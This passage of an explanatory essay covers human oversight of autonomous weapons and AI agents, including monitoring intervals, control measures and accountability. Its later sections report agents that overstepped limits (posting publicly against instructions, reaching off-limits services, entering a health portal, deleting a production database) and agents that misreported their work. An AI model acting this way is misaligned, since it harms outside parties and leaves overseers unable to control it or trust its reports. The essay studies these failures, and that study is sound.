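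The directive comes closest to requiring a live monitor in its exemptions for defensive weapons. A gun like Phalanx can go through the ordinary approval process if a sailor is able to stop it, but otherwise it needs the senior review. Supervised weapons that attack people or are designed for offensive missions also need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

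This policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although people often describe it as a ban. Offensive, fully autonomous weapons would need approval under the policy, and officials have not publicly confirmed whether any exist. Just Security interprets the policy as showing that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons, but the text does not establish that.

### The policy changes of 2026

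In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack, but did not announce it or release the document. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that it includes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

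In Baum and Laux's terms, people would first change from gates to switches and might then have no role in the process. While they were switches, their monitoring would matter more than it does now, because an attack would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. The experience of radar observers, test drivers and Patriot crews suggests that many operators would monitor badly. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

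A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement is compatible with the new chapter because it describes current practice, but it doesn't bind later commanders.

President Trump then ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about the beginning of September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. No new directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest known text. The Pentagon could have revised it quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine, but the secretary of defense would then have to notify the defence committees of Congress within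 30 days and explain the change.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to expand the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she lists cover its commander, career paths for robotics specialists and powers to buy equipment, but none concerns human judgment over the use of force.

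A survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how closely project teams follow existing rules. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects and published the results in October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a general estimate, and some were at an early stage. Still, people who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system can hardly design it for use without monitoring.

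### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants stricter rules than these. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and ban those that target people. It proposed a combination of limits for the rest:

| | US directive | ICRC recommendation |
|---|---|---|
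| Autonomous weapons that target people | Allowed after senior review | Banned |
| Types of target | Those covered by the approval | Limited, for example to objects that are military by nature |
| Time and area | Consistent with the commander's intentions | Limited so that people can judge a specific attack |
| Scale | No separate limit | Limited |
| Presence of civilians | The law of war applies | Limited, for example to situations without civilians |
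| Live supervision | A condition of two exemptions | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |

A limit on scale is useful because a limit on time applies to each weapon separately. The drone watching a road in the earlier example had a 39 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle within an hour. If an army sends 20 such drones to 20 such roads, they will attack about eight civilian vehicles on average, even if each drone stays within its one-hour limit. An American commander could limit the number of drones as one of the directive's "operational constraints", but the directive doesn't specifically require such a limit.

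The demand for supervision is more debatable. A strict requirement would prohibit Harpy even against a lone radar in an empty desert, where a supervisor would probably have no reason to intervene. It would also do little to prevent mistakes with Phalanx, whose crew can comply and still not have time to stop one. But inspectors can check whether a weapon has a communications link and an operator much more easily than whether a desert was empty. A state that insists on supervision for every attack should accept that it is giving up some weapons that could be used lawfully.

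### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) negotiated a draft. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

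The expert group's characterisation depends on what a weapon can do. In a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, says the experts considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose. The US directive relies much more on intended use. The difference affects weapons such as the Altius, an American drone that could reportedly carry out an entire attack by itself but whose operators make the final decision. The Pentagon could class it as semi-autonomous if it had no mode intended for autonomous attacks, whereas the experts' characterisation would seem to include it. An army can quickly change its policy on how a drone is operated, which is a good reason to base the rules on capability.

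The two texts agree more closely on groups of targets. According to the chair, a formation that military personnel have identified counts as a specific group. If personnel specify only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the characterisation.

In den Bosch presented the results the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He listed a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. Governments disagree about what these commit them to. Turkey said that the references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants states to decide for themselves what form control should take. Austria complained that a few delegations had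 made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

Before the review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules, but the conference did not agree to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without promising that it would be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend whether it should be. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. A treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is therefore unlikely to require a live monitor before 2028, if one ever does.

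### Meaningful human control

Campaigners who consider "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. It became popular partly because people could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their definition adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

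Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One test is to change a fact that would change a conscientious commander's mind. For example, she would call off a drone attack on a tank if the crew climbed out with their hands up. If the drone dives anyway, it is not tracking her reasons. "System" here includes the people and organisations around the machine, so an operator with a video link can respond to the surrender even if the drone can't.

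The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or used the system can understand its capabilities and its possible effects on the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An officer who signs a form about software she can't understand doesn't meet this condition, even if the form clearly names her.

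The Patriot losses of 2003 show that having a person at the controls isn't enough. The loss of the Tornado was a failure of tracking, because Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile were too broad. Before the second loss, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" did not have in mind that this would make one fire, so tracing was weak at the crucial step.

A live monitor isn't always necessary either. A Harpy that searches empty desert for 20 minutes could meet both conditions if its commander understands how it selects radars. The same munition would fail the tracking condition if a hospital were beside the radar.

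The definition is more useful for identifying poor control than for certifying good control. Every weapon responds to some reasons and not to others, and the two conditions don't specify how many it must respond to. They also leave it debatable whose reasons are relevant when a commander and the people living near her target want different things. A government would have to answer these questions before it could turn the definition into a rule.

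### Whether a judgment at launch can cover a later strike

In the Just Security example, a tank formation scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive. How the directive applies depends on what the commander ordered:

| Order at launch | Category | What the drones do when the formation has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this formation at this place | Semi-autonomous | Abandon the attack or ask |
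| Attack the tanks from this formation, wherever they are nearby | Unclear | Search, if they can tell these tanks from others |
| Attack any tank in this area during the next hour | Autonomous | Search |

As Just Security points out, a search for single tanks would arguably no longer rest on the commander's judgment about the group, even if the drones stayed inside the original search area. The most troubling design would start with the order in the first row and switch to the order in the last row if the drones found nothing. A fallback normally ends a mission or makes it safer, but this one would turn a semi-autonomous attack into an autonomous one mid-mission.

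Some people think that a launch decision can cover a later strike, and existing weapons give them a strong precedent. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and nobody argues that its commander must decide again just before it hits. The law also judges commanders by what they could reasonably know when they decided. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. On this view, a commander who limits the target, area and time, and has good grounds to expect few civilians, has made the judgment that the law requires.

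Opponents reply that a commander who fires a cruise missile has at least chosen its target. A commander who approves a drone search may not know what the drones will attack, where it will be or who will be nearby. She can't weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of destroying a particular tank if she doesn't know whether the tank will be in a forest or outside a school. The Rendulic case also supports her less than it seems to, because Rendulic was mistaken about the facts, whereas she knows at launch that her information will be out of date when the drones strike.

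The disagreement is partly about what counts as "an attack". If the whole swarm mission is a single attack, the person who launched it judged it once, beforehand, as a commander does with an artillery barrage. If each strike is a separate attack, nobody has judged most of them. The ICRC's demand that people be able to judge a specific attack fits the second interpretation better, although Article 57 doesn't settle which is correct. The longer the search and the larger the area, the less plausible it is to call all the strikes one attack.

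A fixed limit in hours would work poorly because information goes out of date at different rates. If the scattered tanks drive at 40 kilometres per hour, the area where each could be grows from about 35 square kilometres after five minutes to about 5,000 after an hour. A large radar on a concrete base will still be there the next day, but different people may be near it.

A commander's judgment can therefore reasonably cover a strike hours later if the facts it was based on are unlikely to change, or if the weapon can check them and stop. An attack on a warship far from any shipping lane might qualify. In the tank example, the commander approved an attack on a group in a place she knew something about, so her judgment does not cover attacking the tanks after they scatter unless the drones can recognise both the tanks and the civilians near them. If they cannot, the drones should abandon the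 attack or, if they have a link, request her approval again.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

If the drones search anyway and destroy a school bus, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether or how a court could assign command responsibility to the person who approved the original attack. The doctrine makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for which the doctrine could make the commander liable.

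Prosecutors could charge the commander directly, but most war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court require intent and knowledge, and a commander who carelessly trusted the drones did not intend to hit a bus. She might still be guilty of an offence under her own country's military law. The software's developers are even further removed from the event and usually did not intend anything like it.

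The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sometimes nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned about the risk, the commander couldn't predict what the machine would do, and punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon she knows she can't predict is responsible for taking that risk. This reply works well if she knew or should have known about the danger, but less well if the Pentagon had missed a fault in testing and told her in its manuals that the drones would turn back.

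A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual, because international law makes it answerable for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone is personally guilty. It can pay compensation and change its procedures. But victims often have no court where they can bring a claim, and compensation paid by the state may do little to make commanders more careful.

The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A government could go further and hold a commander responsible for everything a weapon does within the limits she set, even if she was careful, much as some lawyers propose for the owners of AI agents. She would then have a strong reason to set narrow limits. It would be unfair to hold only her responsible, though, since the officials who approved the weapon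 had seen test results that she had not.

Investigators also need evidence, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys much of it, and without a communications link it sends no data back. They may be unable to tell whether the drone mistook the bus for a tank, hit it while aiming at something else, or did exactly what its order allowed. An army that wants to hold somebody accountable for such a strike has to keep a copy of the order, the software and the target settings from before the launch.

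## AI agents on long computer tasks

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that receives a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Some agents run for hours. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically worked unwatched from start to finish, and users inspected only the final result. Because an agent leaves a log, it is usually easier to investigate than a drone that has exploded.

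The reasons for letting a submarine dive unsupervised apply only partly to an AI agent on a long computer task. Nobody can contact the submarine under the ice, its orders limit it to a few tasks, and its loss mostly harms its owner. People can contact an agent at almost any moment, so they have to justify leaving it alone, and its mistakes often affect outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

### How computer tasks differ from vehicle missions

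Users give agents rules in ordinary language. A rule like "keep unpublished work confidential" leaves the agent to judge whether a particular email would break it. The Naval Postgraduate School's method instead requires every constraint to be a yes-or-no condition that the vehicle can check, such as whether it is deeper than 20 metres. A model checker can't test the confidentiality rule until somebody translates it into logic, and the translation may lose much of its meaning.

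Agents also have far more possible runs than the school's search mission, which had 18, few enough for a person to read. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 100 steps has 10<sup>100</sup> possible runs, and one that can write its own programs has more than ten actions to choose from. Engineers don't have to test every run, but the runs they test must represent the rest. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For example, an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it, so its clean record can go out of date without warning. They think testers may still be able to support narrow claims about a bounded mission if testing methods mature.

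An agent often has no obvious way to stop safely. A submarine can surface and a rover can stand still, but an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before, and it can't take back an email it has sent. A stopped agent can, however, wait days for an answer, because it doesn't sink or run out of battery. Designers can often make stopping safe by letting the agent write drafts that it can't send, or work on a copy of a database. Somebody then has to approve the result, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

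### A written agenda for the secretary agent

In September 2026 Baum and colleagues set out how people could oversee an agent without reviewing each step. Before the run, the person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda. For their research-group leader, whose agent handles her correspondence, the agenda might contain:

- the agent's purposes, such as answering routine messages and scheduling meetings, and which takes priority when they conflict
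- what it may and may not do, such as which files it may send to whom
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as the leader's duty to her students
- escalation conditions, such as an unfamiliar kind of request or a sudden rise in refusals

The agent then works through the messages by itself, stopping only if it meets an escalation condition. Afterwards the leader reads the logs, compares what the agent did with what she wanted, and revises the agenda for the next run.

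Reading the logs can reveal problems that the leader would miss by approving messages one at a time. Suppose the agent declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the request came late. Each refusal is reasonable, but by the end of the week it has mostly turned away students, who tend to ask at short notice. Or suppose it sends an unpublished manuscript, one message at a time, to six colleagues who each have a good reason to read it. In both cases the harm comes from the pattern, so a live monitor checking each message separately would probably have approved them all. However, by the time the leader reads the log, the students have already missed their meetings.

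Baum and colleagues don't expect the user to write a complete agenda for her agent. Many of its rules come from her roles as supervisor, colleague and employee, and most have exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. With a human secretary, she could explain why a rule matters and ask questions to check that the secretary understood. An agent may answer those questions correctly and still behave differently later, so she has to write down more of her reasons and then check what it does.

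The agenda is only text unless something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to it, build restrictions into the software that makes its decisions, or restrict it from outside, for example with limited accounts and monitors that stop a run. The outside restrictions serve the same purpose as on-board checks and are the easiest to test, since an agent whose account lacks permission to delete files can't delete them, however it interprets its instructions.

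### Four types of failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by the stage at which they occur. For the secretary agent, they could look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never wrote that students take priority | The leader |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software reduced it to "decline low-priority meetings" | The provider |
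| Compliance | The agent received the rule correctly and turned students away anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The log showed the pattern, but she didn't read it | The leader, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

The distinction is useful because each failure needs a different repair. A missing rule has to be added to the agenda, while an agent that ignores the agenda may need retraining. But translation and compliance failures can look identical from outside, since in both cases the leader wrote a good rule and the agent broke it. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of the instructions the agent actually received.

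### Answering for harm without being at fault

An agent might expose a confidential draft even though the leader wrote a sensible agenda, read the logs carefully and saw nothing in its earlier behaviour to suggest that it would. There may then be nobody who can fairly be blamed, as in Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. Baum and colleagues accept that the leader may be blameless but hold that she still owes the people affected an explanation. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea developed earlier by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. The word "strict" comes from law, where a strict liability offence requires no intention or negligence.

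The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for harm that reflects their judgment, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody could have foreseen this leak, so the leader seems to have had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. This is convincing for leaks, a familiar danger that it is her job to prevent, but less convincing for a type of harm that nobody had thought of, because she then had no earlier opportunity either.

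On this account, the author of the draft may demand an answer from the leader even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent it. The leader can answer by justifying what happened, excusing it, showing that it fell outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it, or apologising. If the provider's software also failed, the provider owes a full answer too, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. That seems right, but an answer may not be worth much to the author. It doesn't settle who pays compensation, and people outside the leader's institution may have no recognised way to demand one. Baum and colleagues acknowledge both limits and restrict their account to agents with a single person in charge.

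### Whether the control is an illusion

A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports without changing anything its agent does. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously and reply that their approach makes such pretence easier to recognise, though they don't claim to prevent it. A genuine agenda gives reasons, while one written for an auditor may only list rules. A genuine inspection compares patterns of behaviour with those reasons. The leader has to answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

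The leader could test her control more directly by reversing one of her rules in a trial run and checking whether the agent behaves differently. If it doesn't, she has no control over what that rule covers, however good her records are. This test follows from their requirement that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes.

Inspection may be the weakest part of oversight in practice. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the task more stimulating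 but didn't remove their doubts. Those doubts were reasonable, since the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. The study was small and covered the tutors' experience of the work, so it can't show how many errors they missed. But if reviewing five conversations a week can feel pointless, reviewing a daily log with hundreds of entries probably will too.

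### How far apart human checks can be

The leader can read the log every hour or every evening. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a simple way to calculate how long she can wait. They assume that the agent starts from a correct state and gets each step right with a probability of at least *p*, provided that all the steps since the last check were right. The probability that *L* steps in a row are right is then at least *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. If she wants this to be no lower than a target *τ* when she checks, the longest permissible run is

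*L*<sub>max</sub> = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, the result is 13 steps. If the secretary agent handles 40 messages an hour and each message counts as one step, the formula gives these intervals:

| Chance that each message is right | Interval for a 50% target | Interval for a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 messages (20 minutes) | 2 messages (3 minutes) |
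| 99% | 68 messages (1 hour 42 minutes) | 10 messages (15 minutes) |
| 99.9% | 692 messages (17 hours) | 105 messages (2 hours 38 minutes) |

At 95 per cent accuracy and a 90 per cent target, the leader would have to check after every second message, which would save her little or no work over answering them herself. At 99.9 per cent accuracy and the lower target, she could check once a day. But she needs evidence before she assumes 99.9 per cent accuracy. By the rule of three, she would have to see the agent handle about 3,000 messages without an error, which is 75 hours of its work.

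The result also depends on how good the checker is. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps with eight checks, at most 13 steps apart. If the checker finds and repairs 99 per cent of the faulty stretches between checks and never introduces errors into correct ones, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8 per cent. If the checker repairs only 80 per cent, that upper bound rises to 56 per cent.

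With the better checker, a single check at the end gives a limit of only 1 per cent, because she has only one chance to miss something. This doesn't mean that people should check less often, because the calculation assumes that she can repair 100 steps as reliably as 13 and leaves out any harm an error does before she checks. Li and colleagues warn that the two limits can't show which schedule is better.

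Regular checks cannot protect against a single irreversible action, however often they occur. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to make changes, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover it. Li and colleagues therefore add a check immediately before any serious irreversible action. Baum and Laux call this kind of check a gate.

Frequent checks also fail if the checker reads only the agent's own record. When an agent cites a paper that doesn't exist, the reference looks real until somebody searches for the paper. In tests that Baum and colleagues cite, some agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if two possible runs leave the same record but only one kept to the goal, a monitor that sees only the record can't be right about both. The leader should therefore sometimes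 look in her calendar and outbox, and ask a student whether the promised meeting took place.

### When a person should take over

A fixed interval ignores what has just happened. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a rate of errors that jumps after each error and then declines. In simplified form, the rate at time *t* is

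*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)

where *μ* is the ordinary rate, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the time of each earlier error, and *φ* is the extra risk that remains from it.

The researchers found some evidence for this pattern in two sets of agent records. In both, a model given information about earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model without it. The evidence is preliminary, because one set had only 52 errors in the sessions used for testing, and the labels for those errors were provisional. In the other set, agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions, or 3 per cent. If every step carried that risk, the formula for spacing checks would allow 22 steps between checks for a 50 per cent target.

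Yan and colleagues then trained software to decide in a simulation when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand the work back. When the agent started in charge, the person worked 46.4 per cent of the time. That share fell to 0.9 per cent when errors had half as much influence on later errors, and rose to 73.6 per cent when they had one and a half times as much. The shares depend on invented costs, but the differences between them show that two agents with the same ordinary error rate may need very different amounts of supervision.

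The simulation assumes that someone learns of each error promptly and that closer checking keeps errors from spreading. If the leader reads the log only in the evening, she can't take over after the first mistake of the morning. An agent that runs unwatched would need software that detects the mistake and alerts her.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after failures that earlier tests had not revealed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes two of these failures. In one, researchers told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but after more than an hour it posted them on a public website. In the other, it tried to obtain private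 solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

According to an OpenAI statement in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, earlier models that met a restriction would "simply stop and return to the user", but a newer model often kept trying. The earlier behaviour gave users a fallback and an escalation condition that perhaps nobody had designed, and they lost both when the more persistent model arrived. An engineer who wants an agent to stop at a limit has to build and test that behaviour for each new model.

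OpenAI restored limited access only after writing new tests based on the failures, retraining the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and adding a monitor that follows the whole run and can end it. Users also got better ways to watch a session and intervene. The monitor is mainly an on-board check, because it doesn't wait for a person. Detecting violations is harder for it than for a geofence, since a series of steps can break a rule even when each step looks harmless. Engineers therefore probably can't prove that the monitor works, though they might be able to do so for a simple switch.

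Later incidents showed that detecting a problem doesn't ensure that it is stopped quickly. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 20 September an agent in training reached an outside service that was off limits. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for stopping a run.

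In another case, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June and opened some private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, almost eight weeks later and too late to affect that run, and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

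Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigations, and it can't be used to calculate a failure rate without the total number of runs. OpenAI's response is still informative, because the company knows its models well and has decided to watch them more closely even though not doing so would save money. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one reason for stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed close monitoring of behaviour among its measures for using models internally.

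These incidents are a strong reason not to let a general-purpose agent with wide access run for hours without a monitor that can stop it. They are a much weaker reason not to let an agent run unmonitored if it can only save drafts in one mailbox. That agent is more like the submarine, because software outside it enforces its limits and an unfinished draft harms nobody.

### What Article 14 requires

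Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The secretary agent probably isn't one while it arranges meetings, but it could become one if the leader let it filter job applications. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

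- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor its operation for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary skills.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with these requirements. Readable logs help people monitor the agent, an agenda that states its reasons helps them interpret what it did, and revisable rules and outside restrictions help them override and stop it. They don't discuss over-reliance in this comparison, although a leader is likely to start skimming the logs after a month without errors.

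Advance limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because they don't enable anyone to reverse a particular decision during the run. But the article requires that people be able to monitor and intervene, which doesn't obviously require constant watching. An agenda set in advance could therefore be enough if it came with escalation conditions, a way to stop the agent safely, and a person who can respond before the harm is done. Baum and colleagues likewise treat advance limits as an addition to intervention during the run. For many agents, the safe stop would be the hardest of these to provide, and an agent that can send emails or delete records might need a person's approval for those actions.

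It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for the agenda. Writing it seems to be the user's job under Article 26, but a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. They believe that current agents don't meet the conditions their approach sets, and that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. In their view, whether a high-risk use before then would breach Article 14 depends on the individual case.
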